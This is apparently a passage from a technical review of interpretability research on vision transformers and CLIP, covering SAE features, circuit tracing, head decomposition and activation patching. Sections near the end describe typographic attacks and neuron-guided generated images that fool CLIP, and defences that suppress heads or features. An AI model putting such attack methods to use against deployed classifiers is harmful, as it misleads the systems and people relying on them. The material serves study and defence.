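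The patch grid affects what early features detect. L0#5 (feature 5 in layer 0, the first layer) responds to L-shaped corners inside a single patch, but not to the same corners when they straddle several patches. A convolutional network largely avoids this problem because its windows overlap, so a corner cut by the edge of one window falls inside another. The first step of a vision transformer uses the same weights for every patch, but the patches do not overlap. Shifting an image by 16 pixels, the width of a patch, moves the same patches to new positions, but shifting it by 8 pixels produces different patches.

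Position detectors are a further difference. These features respond to a place in the image regardless of what is there. Kim and colleagues found them automatically, with a method from language-model research that measures how much a feature's activity reveals about a patch's position:

$$I=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[r_p\log\frac{r_p}{r}+(1-r_p)\log\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\right].$$

Here $T$ is the number of patches, $r_p$ is how often the feature is active at position $p$, and $r$ is how often it is active overall. A feature that is active equally often at every position scores zero. With natural logarithms, a feature that is always active in one row of a 14-by-14 grid and never elsewhere scores 0.26. Kim and colleagues counted every feature above 0.05 as a position detector, and report that other reasonable thresholds gave similar results.

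In early layers these features pick out rows, columns or single patches, and in deeper layers they cover more diffuse areas. Together they cover the entire grid. Vision transformers receive a learned vector for each position, so they have position information at the start, and the SAEs show that it remains readable in later layers.

### How the circuit method works

Kim and colleagues' residual replacement model is a graph for one image. Its nodes are the SAE features at each layer, plus an error node for whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Edges connect features in adjacent layers. Building a circuit from this graph takes four steps.

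The researchers first choose an output measure $m$. For a classification, $m$ is the target class's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) minus the average logit of all classes. For a curve detector, $m$ is that feature's activation.

Second, they estimate the importance of the edge from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ by attribution patching:

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u').$$

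The baseline $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. Suppose $u$ is 3 on this image and its median is 1. If raising $u$ by one unit raises $d$ by 0.5, and raising $d$ by one unit raises $m$ by 0.4, the edge has importance $0.4\times0.5\times(3-1)=0.4$.

Third, they select features backwards, from the last layer to the first. In the last layer, they take the $k$ features that matter most for the output. In each earlier layer, they take the $k$ features whose edges to those already selected have the largest total importance. Earlier methods for language models ranked each feature by its total effect on everything after it, which can select a feature that matters for the output but has little connection to the rest of the circuit.

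Fourth, they sum the effects over tokens, so that each feature is a single node wherever in the image it is active. With 197 tokens, each pair of features has 38,809 pairs of tokens. Because only the total is needed, one backward pass per later feature is enough, which makes the calculation about 200 times faster and reduces it to a few seconds per image.

Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, partly because of how they pass through attention and normalisation. To correct this, Kim and colleagues adapted LibraGrad, which removes some backward paths and rescales others so that the inputs' contributions and a bias term add up exactly to the output. They left the bias term, which reflects interactions between features, out of their analysis.

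### How much of the model's behaviour the circuits reproduce

To test a circuit $C$, the researchers compare its output with that of the full graph $G$ and of an empty circuit:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

They did this for 1,500 random ImageNet images and eleven circuit sizes, from no features to all of them, and combined the results into one score. The table gives these scores as percentages.

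| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Neurons, full method | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features, earlier selection method and plain gradients | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Features, backward selection and plain gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Features, full method | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

Each score summarises circuits of all sizes, so a score of 94.1 does not mean that a small circuit reproduces 94.1 per cent of the output. Even random circuits score between 25 and 30, because the largest of them contain almost everything. Feature circuits still score much higher than neuron circuits in the table. In CLIP, the best neuron circuits score only about seven points higher than random ones.

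Some of the credit may belong to the error nodes. Each counts as one node, like a feature, but can carry everything the SAE missed. In the published circuit for a green apple, the error term seems to contribute substantially to two of the layer transitions.

The score also depends heavily on the corrected gradients, which raise CLIP's score from 52.2 to 82.3. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) avoid gradients by using real activation patching. They erase an object from a photograph, fill the gap with plausible background, and replace the signal along one connection with the signal from the altered picture. If the class score hardly changes, they remove the connection. They report faithful circuits up to ten times sparser than those of earlier methods, and their comparisons included two gradient-based methods. Each node is a whole attention head or MLP, so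 the circuits cannot show how a curve feature arises, but the same kind of patching could check the connections between features.

Kim and colleagues ran a partial check of this sort, which they call causality. They removed a circuit's features at one layer and measured how much the activations of its features in later layers fell. The average drop was 54.5 per cent for the ViT, 54.8 for DINOv2 and 53.8 for CLIP, compared with 31 to 36 per cent for random circuits. These figures, like those for faithfulness, combine circuits of many sizes.

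The selected connections therefore have real effects, but much of each later feature remains without them. An older method for convolutional networks, which Kim and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, did equally well or slightly better on causality (57.2, 54.8 and 55.1 per cent), but its faithfulness was only 56.3, 41.3 and 36.7. High faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right internal path.

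### A green apple and a freight car

The circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple keeps three features per layer. From layer 0 to layer 5, they mainly respond to green. Detectors of round shapes appear in layer 6, and detectors of round fruit replace them by layer 8. A feature active only for Granny Smith apples appears in layer 9 and dominates the final classification. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) used transcoders and found a similar order in CLIP and DINO, with colours and simple shapes in early layers and objects in later ones.

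Much of the apple circuit consists of features that the residual stream carries forward. For every pair of adjacent layers, the circuit contains a feature from the earlier layer and the feature in the next layer whose direction is most similar to it. Most of the strongest edges connect such similar features. An edge from "green" in one layer to "green" in the next mostly means that nothing has overwritten the first, whereas each layer of InceptionV1 computes its neurons anew.

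The step from layer 3 to layer 4 looks more like building a new feature by combining earlier ones. Two layer-3 features have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with a layer-4 feature, and their combination has a similarity of 0.62. No single layer-3 feature exceeds 0.68, so the combination is nearly as close as the best individual match.

The freight-car circuit showed that the model had learned a misleading association between graffiti and freight cars. ImageNet's freight cars are often covered in graffiti, and the circuit's final freight-car feature draws on features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Kim and colleagues removed the graffiti feature. They made similar edits for six other classes already known to have such associations, for example removing eucalyptus for koalas and bird feeders for hummingbirds.

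They then measured AUC, the probability that a random image containing the real object gets a higher class score than a random image containing only the misleading feature. Averaged over the classes, AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.848. SpuFix, a method that analyses all the training images of a class, reached an AUC of 0.917.

That is a useful result for an edit found from one image per class. But a person had to recognise the misleading feature, and knew beforehand that the class had one. The researchers also did not compare this edit with removing a different feature from the same circuit, so the result does not show how much the choice of feature mattered.

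### How similar the curve circuits are

The supervised ViT's example is L3#801, which detects the upper half of a curve. In its circuit, colour-contrast features in layer 0 feed a line detector in layer 1. Line detectors feed a curve detector in layer 2, and curve and line detectors together feed L3#801. Kim and colleagues call this mechanistically similar to InceptionV1, where the Distill researchers had found circuits that build lines from contrast and curves from lines. They also show one curve circuit in each of DINOv2 and CLIP, in which lines at different angles combine into curves.

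The component features and their order match, but the evidence that the mechanism is the same is weaker. In InceptionV1, the crucial evidence was that the positive weights formed an arc. Kim and colleagues' graph adds up effects over tokens, which discards such spatial arrangements. A circuit that combines lines along an arc could therefore look the same in the graph as one that combines the same lines scattered across the picture.

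Inhibition is also hard to see with this method. InceptionV1's curve detectors have negative weights from detectors for the opposite orientation. On an image of an upper curve, the detector for a lower curve will usually be inactive and close to its median. The factor $u-u'$ is then about zero, and so is the edge's importance, even if a lower curve would cause strong inhibition. A graph for one image will therefore generally miss the connection, although reading the weights would reveal it.

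A more basic problem is that the residual replacement model connects one layer's features directly to the next layer's, skipping the attention step, which is the only one that can combine the pieces of a curve that spans several patches. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures attention and the MLPs only indirectly. Transcoder studies, such as Ding and colleagues' work and *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), add other parts of the computation to the graph, but Ding and colleagues also average activations over patches.

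The Distill researchers gave seven arguments for their curve detectors, and the retest repeats some of them. It includes natural images that activate the features, drawn curves and an approximate account of the circuit. It omits images optimised to activate a feature, which Kim and colleagues consider less interpretable in vision transformers. It also omits a test of whether rotating a photograph moves the activation from one detector to the next. Nobody seems to have built a transformer's curve circuit by hand, as the Distill researchers did for InceptionV1.

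### Findings without a retest in transformers

No published study appears to have looked for high-low frequency detectors in a vision transformer. The original experiment would be easy to repeat with SAE features by drawing images with fine stripes on one side and broad stripes on the other, then varying the orientation and the ratio of the two frequencies. AttentionViz included wave patterns of varying frequency and angle, but a high-low frequency detector responds to two frequencies side by side.

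Earlier work cited in *Beyond Compression* (2026) gives a reason to expect a difference here. It argues that self-attention increasingly blurs fine detail in deeper layers. If so, a transformer would have to compare the two sides early, before the fine texture fades. Kim and colleagues found features for low-frequency textures, which could supply one of the two inputs.

Weight banding also has not been retested in vision transformers. *Weight Banding* (2021) describes horizontal stripes that form in the last convolutional layer's weights when a network averages each channel over the whole image before classifying it. Rotating the training images by 90 degrees made the stripes vertical. Removing the averaging step eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but not in VGG19. The researchers suspect the stripes preserve information about vertical position that the averaging would otherwise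 destroy.

A vision transformer that classifies from its CLS token has no such averaging step, and its position detectors already carry the information. Transformers that average their patch tokens at the end would be a better comparison.

*Branch Specialization* groups branch specialization with weight banding and equivariance as larger structures in a network. Equivariance has been only partly retested, since the ViT's curve features cover all angles but nobody has shown that the connections behind them rotate to match. The nearest counterpart to a branch in a transformer is the attention head. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) notes that individual heads in DINOv2 capture different semantic features within an image. It remains open whether heads also divide up low-level features, as InceptionV1's branches do, with curve detectors concentrated in one of them.

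Two circuits from InceptionV1's later layers have not been found in vision transformers either. One recognises dogs' heads in any pose, using separate pathways for heads facing left and right that inhibit each other over three layers before later neurons combine them. Kim and colleagues traced a circuit in DINOv2 for a picture of a goose, in which features for the left and right sides of the eye merge into a general animal-eye feature. This resembles the combining step in InceptionV1, but there is no evidence of mutual inhibition. In the other circuit, a layer detects cars with a dedicated neuron, and the next layer spreads that neuron's output over dog neurons. Kim and colleagues' SAEs separate mixed features within each layer of a transformer, but nobody appears to have traced a transformer feature from its own neuron into superposition, where it shares neurons with other features.

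## Tracing CLIP's outputs to attention heads, and activation patching in vision transformers

Kim and colleagues followed features from one layer to the next. With CLIP, a researcher can also start from the final image vector and calculate how much each part of the network contributed to it.

### CLIP's image vector as a sum

CLIP's vision transformer takes the final value of the CLS token and multiplies it by a matrix $P$, which maps it into the space that images and texts share. Since every layer only adds to the residual stream, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, could write the image vector as

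$$v(I)=P\,z^{0}_{\text{CLS}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,[\mathrm{Attn}^{l}]_{\text{CLS}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}]_{\text{CLS}} .$$

The attention terms split further, because each head gives the CLS token a weighted sum over all tokens:

$$P\,[\mathrm{Attn}^{l}]_{\text{CLS}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N}c_{i,l,h},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}.$$

Here $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention that the CLS token pays to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. The formulas omit the normalisation steps, which rescale the terms without changing the sum's structure.

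Each $c_{i,l,h}$ lies in the shared space, so we can take its dot product with the vector of any phrase. For the phrase "a photo of a dog", these products measure how much each head, at each patch, raised or lowered the image's score for dog. Summing them over patches gives a head's contribution, and summing over layers and heads gives a patch's contribution.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter by mean ablation, which replaces a term with its average over many images. Ablating all the MLP terms lowered the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP's ViT-L from 75.3 to 74.1 per cent. Ablating all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference. These figures measure only the layers' direct contributions to the output, because the ablation doesn't change what earlier layers pass to later ones.

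### Labelling heads with sentences

To find out what a head contributes, the researchers recorded its output $c_k$ on many images and compared it with 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. Their algorithm, TextSpan, picks the description $r_j$ along which the head's outputs vary most, removes that direction from the outputs and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats:

$$j^*=\arg\max_j\,\mathrm{Var}_k\langle r_j,c_k\rangle,\qquad u=\frac{r_{j^*}}{\|r_{j^*}\|},\qquad c_k\leftarrow c_k-(u^{\top}c_k)\,u .$$

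For one head in layer 22 of ViT-L, the top descriptions include "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Another head's list consists of places such as the Arizona desert and Rio de Janeiro. Other heads cover colours, textures or letters of the alphabet, and many have no clear theme. People supply the summary labels, which can oversimplify. The head labelled "Counting" has "Image with six subjects" near the top but also "The number fifteen", so it may respond to written numbers as well as to the number of objects in the picture.

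CLIP still reached 72.8 per cent on ImageNet with 60 descriptions for each of the 64 heads in the last four layers and everything else ablated. This is weaker support for the labels than it seems, because a head in ViT-L has only 64 output dimensions, and 60 directions cover nearly all of them whatever the descriptions mean. The descriptions also did better than random directions at every number tested, from 10 upwards, which is stronger evidence for the labels.

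A better test of the labels is whether they predict the effect of removing a head. The Waterbirds dataset puts photographs of water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds, and CLIP often classifies the bird by the background. Gandelsman and colleagues ablated the direct contributions of all the heads they had labelled as location heads. In ViT-L, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent. When they ablated ten random heads instead, the best result in five trials was 57.7 per cent. The gain was much smaller in the larger ViT-H, from 37.2 to 43.3 per cent.

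A map of each patch's contribution shows where in the image the evidence for a phrase enters. The researchers turned these maps into outlines by marking every patch above a threshold as part of the object. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures, they classified 75.2 per cent of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 70.3 per cent for the best earlier method in their comparison. The overlap with the true regions was 54.5 per cent, up from 47.5. The model was not trained in segmentation, so its late patch tokens evidently still carry mostly local information, even after many layers of attention that could have mixed them.

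The labelling depends on CLIP's shared space. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* extends the labelling to other vision transformers by learning a linear map from their components' contributions into CLIP's space.

### What neurons contribute through later heads

MLPs add little to CLIP's output directly, but their neurons can still affect it through later attention layers. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, calculated this contribution. A neuron $n$ in layer $l$ with activation $p_i$ on token $i$ adds $p_i w_n$ to that token, and later heads carry some of it to the CLS token:

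$$\varphi_n(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}p_i(I)\,\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\;P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w_n .$$

The usual alternative is to ablate neurons and run the rest of the network, which measures their whole indirect effect. When the researchers did this to all neurons in layer 9 of a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches, accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent. It fell to 29.6 per cent when they removed only the second-order effects. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later components make up for missing ones. The second calculation shows what the neurons contribute without this compensation, so the lower figure does not mean that the model needs the layer more than the first test suggests.

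Each neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2 per cent of images, and a multiple of one fixed direction could replace that effect with hardly any loss of accuracy. The researchers described the neurons' directions in words and found that the directions were polysemantic. One, for example, points towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

They used such overlaps to fool CLIP. For a pair of classes, they collected words that important neurons associate with the wrong class, then had a text-to-image model draw the right class together with the things those words describe. CLIP classified an average of 22.7 out of 100 dog pictures as deer, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For the four other pairs of classes, the attack succeeded between 5 and 8 times. That is a low rate for an attack, but the pictures were new, so the descriptions had captured something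 real about the neurons. Segmentation also improved slightly when it used the neurons, with 78.1 per cent of pixels labelled correctly, compared with 76.5 per cent for the method based on heads.

### Classifying every patch

The logit lens applies a language model's output matrix to its intermediate activations. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph adapted this method to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's thousand categories. The model's classifier normally receives only the CLS token, but Joseph applied it to each patch token and displayed the highest-scoring category as an emoji.

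In the last layer, the result is a rough segmentation. For a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet, the classifier labels the cat's patches as cat and the toilet's patches as toilet. It has to choose one of its thousand categories for every patch, and it labels the middle of a green apple as a bagel. Earlier layers give poorer results. The classifier labels the cat's patches as dog when the lens is applied before the ninth block, and as cat only when it is applied before the tenth. The lens skips the remaining layers and uses a classifier fitted to the last one, so a wrong label may only mean that the information is still in another form.

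A correct label also does not show that the model uses the information. In a transformer that classifies from the CLS token, the last layer's output patch tokens have no influence on the prediction. Identifying the parts that do influence it requires an intervention. When Joseph patched the output of a single layer 11 head at the CLS token, the prediction changed from tabby cat to Border collie. This was one example, and Joseph left open whether the head determines the choice between cats and dogs in other images.

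### Minimal pairs

Activation patching attributes a change in the output to whatever differs between two inputs. Ideally the inputs are a minimal pair, meaning they differ in only one property. Minimal pairs are hard to make from photographs because changing one property often changes others. For example, realistically changing a car's color would also change its reflection in the road.

Adding noise avoids the need for a second picture. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough noise to all the image tokens to reduce a model's accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time from the clean run. But noise destroys the object, its colour and its surroundings together, so a component that restores the right answer could be carrying information about any of them. *V-SEAM* (2025) instead edits one attribute, object or relation in the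 picture before patching, much as Żukowska and colleagues erase an object and fill the gap. This isolates the edited feature only to the extent that the edit leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

Artificial images allow more control, because the experimenter can decide which tokens change. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies transformers that count objects, using pictures that contain either object A alone or both A and B. In early layers, copying B's token from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from one to two. In the middle layers, copying A's token from the one-object run into the two-object run changed the answer from two to one. Object A looks the same in both pictures, so by then attention must have brought information about the count into its token. A pair of images is therefore "minimal" only at a particular layer, since a pair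 that differs at one token in the input can differ at every token a few layers later.

### How vision transformers compare two objects

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) swapped only part of a token's representation. They fine-tuned vision transformers to detect whether two objects matched in both shape and colour, using 16 shapes and 16 colours. Each object fitted exactly within one patch or a block of four, so the researchers knew which tokens represented it.

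They then tried to exchange the colour of an object inside the network without touching its shape. If $h_B$ is the object's activation in the base image and $h_S$ the activation of an object in a second image, the patched activation is

$$h'=h_B+R^{\top}MR\,(h_S-h_B).$$

The matrix $R$ rotates the activation, and $M$ keeps some of the rotated coordinates and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts both until the swaps have the expected effect. For example, if the base image shows a red and a blue square, and the swap changes the colour encoded in the blue square's activation to red, the model should answer "same".

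In CLIP, trained swaps worked in the early layers, separately for colour and for shape, but from layer 5 onwards they did no better than chance. The attention patterns fit this timing. Tokens at first attended mostly to their own object, with a peak in layer 3, and attention to the other object peaked in layer 6. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the model first describes each object and then compares the descriptions. However, a trained swap can find directions that produce the right answer even though the model does not normally use them. The researchers acknowledge this criticism and ran a control experiment to address it.

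They also inserted vectors for colours and shapes that no object had. The comparison still worked well when the inserted vector was the sum of two real colour or shape vectors, but failed when it was random. The comparison is therefore more general than matching against a list of memorised objects, though not fully abstract.

In a harder task, the model had to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, "same" or "different". A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could read each pair's relation from layer 5 onwards. At layer 5, adding the probe's direction for "different" to the activations for a matching pair reliably reversed the model's judgment of that pair. In deeper layers the probe was just as accurate, but adding the direction no longer reliably reversed the judgment, apparently because the model had already used the information.

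DINOv2 gave similar results, but the original DINO showed no such sequence on the harder task. A transformer trained from scratch on that task stayed at chance (50.1 per cent). Adding two training losses, one for separating shape from colour and one for attending in the right order, raised its accuracy to 94.1 per cent, though neither was enough alone. This is good evidence that the two stages help, at least for coloured shapes on a plain grid.

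### Finding circuits automatically

Lepori and colleagues began with a hypothesis about the algorithm. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, began with example pictures of a concept. For a neuron $m$ in one layer and $n$ in the next, they computed

$$A(m\to n)=\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;|a_m|\,\frac{\partial\|a_n\|_2}{\partial a_m},$$

which is large when $m$ is active on these pictures and has a strong influence on $n$. The algorithm keeps a fixed number of neurons per layer and goes back and forth through the layers until the selection stops changing. With 100 photographs of cars and five neurons per layer, it recovered all four neurons of InceptionV1's known car circuit, along with other neurons that respond to cars.

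To test such circuits, the researchers fine-tuned InceptionV1 on pictures that each contain two objects, such as a sports car and a loafer, and treated each pair as a category. They set the circuit's neurons in one layer to zero and kept the neurons outside the circuit in the next layer at their original values. Without the sports-car circuit, the model divided its probability roughly equally among the categories that contain a loafer. Removing the neurons with the largest weights instead had almost no effect, so large weights alone are a poor guide to which neurons matter for a given picture.

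### Heads that carry written words

A typographic attack places a misleading word in an image. If someone tapes a note with the word "iPod" to an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as an iPod. These attacks are convenient for patching because the photographs with and without the word are close to a minimal pair. Two photographs with different words of equal length in the same place would be even closer, since adding a word also hides part of the picture and introduces sharp edges.

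Rajaram and colleagues had CLIP distinguish red from green traffic lights in pictures with the wrong colour written on them. They used 50 images to find a circuit for the text, and setting its neurons to zero raised accuracy from 3 to 87 per cent. The paper does not name the version of CLIP, but it describes channels, which suggests a convolutional network. The circuit may be specific to the few words in the test.

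Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, located the effect in the attention heads of CLIP's vision transformers. Linear probes on the CLS token could barely identify the written word in early layers. Their accuracy rose steeply in the second half of the network, whereas accuracy on the object rose gradually. The researchers then wrote words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by the share of its attention to patches that fell on the text:

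$$T_{l,h}=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{text}}\alpha_i^{l,h}(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i^{l,h}(x)} .$$

They started with the highest-scoring head and set the heads' contributions to the CLS token to zero, skipping heads whose removal did not help and stopping before accuracy on normal images fell by a percentage point. This removed 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B. Accuracy on images from 100 ImageNet categories rose from 46.9 to 66.8 per cent when the images contained misleading words, and from 74.4 to 75.0 per cent when they did not.

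In a second experiment, Hufe and colleagues left the heads in place and shifted only the CLS token's attention. Moving attention from the patches to the CLS token itself weakened the attack, and moving it back to the patches strengthened the attack. These effects in both directions are better evidence than ablation alone that the word reaches the CLS token through these heads.

These heads also help the model recognise printed words. Without them, ViT-B's accuracy at that task fell by 30.5 points, to 25.0 per cent. The patch tokens still contain the text after the edit, so the edit may not protect systems that use those tokens, such as the vision-language model LLaVA. Ordinary software that finds text in the image and blurs it gave higher accuracy under attack than the edit for all five model sizes (79.6 against 68.8 per cent for ViT-G), though it has to process every image.

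Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, chose the heads differently. They trained a transcoder with a separate encoder for each head in the last fifth of the layers, then used CLIP to measure the similarity among the images that activate each feature, a score they called clarity. Images that activate a feature for writing often have little else in common, so low clarity marks a head as a candidate. A feature for a colour might also score low, but a second score, based on how much the text patches support a feature, picked out largely the same heads. Liu and colleagues then moved all of the CLS token's attention in these heads away from the patches.

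The table gives their results as accuracy in per cent, averaged over five sizes of CLIP. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT contain typographic attacks written on notes. Defense-Prefix is an earlier method that learns an addition to the text prompt.

| Method | Normal images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
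| Hufe and colleagues | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, text patches | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, clarity, adaptive | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

The adaptive version suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on images without text. This nearly eliminates the performance loss on normal images but sacrifices some protection. Setting the threshold also requires labelled examples of attacks, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. Liu and colleagues did not include blurring in this comparison.

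## Sparse autoencoders on CLIP and DINO

An attention head is a coarse unit that often carries several kinds of information, while an SAE can have tens of thousands of features for one layer. Kim and colleagues' survey of 6,600 features showed that people can interpret many of them, but not that the labels are correct or that a second SAE would learn the same features.

### Testing a label by suppressing the feature

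In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) treat a feature's label as a hypothesis. They trained SAEs with 24,576 features on 100 million patch activations from layer 11 of 12-layer CLIP and DINOv2 models. A user selects part of a picture, such as the wing of a blue jay, and the software displays other images that activate the same features. If the images for one feature all show blue feathers, the hypothesis is that the feature represents blue feathers and that a bird classifier relies on it.

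The researchers then change the feature's strength from $f_j$ to $f'_j$ and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct:

$$x'=(x-\hat x)+\hat x'=x+(f'_j-f_j)\,d_j .$$

The reconstruction error cancels out, so the intervention only moves the activation along the feature's direction $d_j$. Suppressing the blue-feather feature changed the classifier's answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a yellow-feather feature changed the answer from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. A segmentation model built on DINOv2 labelled the sand in a beach picture as "earth, ground" or "water" after a sand feature was suppressed in every patch. Its labels for the rest of the picture hardly changed.

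These results are more specific than a drop in accuracy, since a person who knew the labels could have predicted them. But they are selected examples, and Stevens and colleagues do not report how often such predictions succeed for randomly chosen features, or what happens if the activation moves equally far in another direction.

Stevens and colleagues also used the SAEs to compare CLIP with DINOv2. One CLIP feature responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responds to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activate it most are of lamps. Another CLIP feature responds to crashes in both photographs and cartoons, and it has no good match in DINOv2. Stevens and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's training on text, which is plausible because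 captions often name countries and events. However, the two models also learned from different images, and a concept missing from a model's SAE may still be present in the model itself.

### Where a feature is active and what activates it

Suppressing a feature tests its effect on the output, but the feature's label still comes from the patches where it is active, which may not contain what activated it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* therefore traces feature activations in CLIP's ViT-L back to the input by dividing each one among the patches that contributed to it. A feature labelled "despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but the patches responsible showed spilled pills and a frowning face.

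To check the method, the researchers started with a blank image and inserted patches of the original in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered faster when they ranked patches by contribution rather than by activation. A mostly blank image is unlike CLIP's training data, but this affects both rankings.

They also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Before layer 9, the only features active away from their cause were a few on the CLS token. The share of such features peaked at about 14 per cent in layer 22, where they tend to be abstract, such as "three". The judgments are subjective, and with a sample of 100, the true share in that layer could be from about 8 to 22 per cent. Where a feature is active is evidently a fair guide to its cause for most features, but a poor one for some of the most interesting.

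The location of some DINOv2 features is even more misleading. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 features on the model and calculated which features matter for different tasks. A linear classifier with weights $W$ computes $Wa$ from an activation $a$. If $a\approx\sum_j z_j d_j$, feature $j$ contributes $z_j\,W d_j$ to the scores, and its importance is the average of this contribution over many images. ImageNet classification used "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere except on the object. Someone who looked only at the highlighted patches would label such a feature as background. Segmentation relied more on features for boundaries, and depth estimation on three families of visual depth cues.

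### How many features can steer CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured steering across thousands of features. They trained SAEs with 49,152 features on CLIP's ViT-B/32, set one feature at a time to a high value on all tokens, and compared the resulting image vector with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. If $P_i(v)$ is the probability of word $v$ for image $i$ before steering and $\tilde P_i(v)$ the probability afterwards, a feature's steerability is

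$$S_f=\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\big)^2 .$$

A feature that moves all the probability to one previously unlikely word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over $n$ such words scores about $1/n$. The threshold for calling a feature steerable was 0.10, which corresponds to about ten words. Of 12,000 features sampled from layer 11, 1,322 passed (11 per cent), and about 100 of these had nearly perfect scores. For example, a "dragon" feature made CLIP match every picture with that word. The score doesn't measure whether the promoted words are related in meaning, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally scores as high as one that promotes two synonyms.

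About the same share of ordinary neurons as SAE features was steerable. The SAE's advantage was its size. In a sample of a quarter of the SAE's features and a quarter of the layer's neurons, the 12,288 features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words and the 192 neurons reached about 50, so neurons reached more words per unit. The paper gives no comparison with an equally large set of random directions, which would show how much the SAE's training contributed.

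Layer 11 is also the last layer, followed only by a normalisation and the final projection. At the strength used for the test (150), the feature's direction overwhelms everything else in the image vector. The score therefore mainly measures which words the direction points towards, rather than what the feature does at strengths found in real images.

Suppressing features is a more realistic test because it removes something the model has computed. Joseph and colleagues selected features that were more active on average when a misleading property was present, and set them to zero. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, CLIP's judgment of gender depends partly on whether the hair is blond. Suppressing the blondness features in layer 7 or 8 raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 77.8 to 81.1 per cent. The reported accuracies change in steps of 1/180, which suggests that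 the group has 180 pictures and the gain was only six pictures. A looser selection, which allowed some loss of accuracy on other groups, reached 86.7 per cent. On Waterbirds, the stricter selection raised the worst group's accuracy from 22.4 to 24.6 per cent, and the looser one raised it to 36.6 per cent.

Suppressing random features changed almost nothing, so the effect depends on which features one selects. A harder test would be to suppress other features that are as active on these pictures as the selected ones, because many random features may be inactive anyway.

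To counter typographic attacks, the researchers suppressed 495 features in the last layer, about 1 per cent of the dictionary. By that layer, the CLS token already contains information about the written word, whereas Hufe and colleagues intervened on the attention heads that carry this information to the token. The table shows percentage accuracy under attack.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
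|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| SAE features suppressed | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

Suppression lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. Alone, it beat Defense-Prefix on one of the three datasets, by one point. Combining the two methods gave a more useful gain on Disentangling, and they are easy to combine because Defense-Prefix changes only the text side of CLIP.

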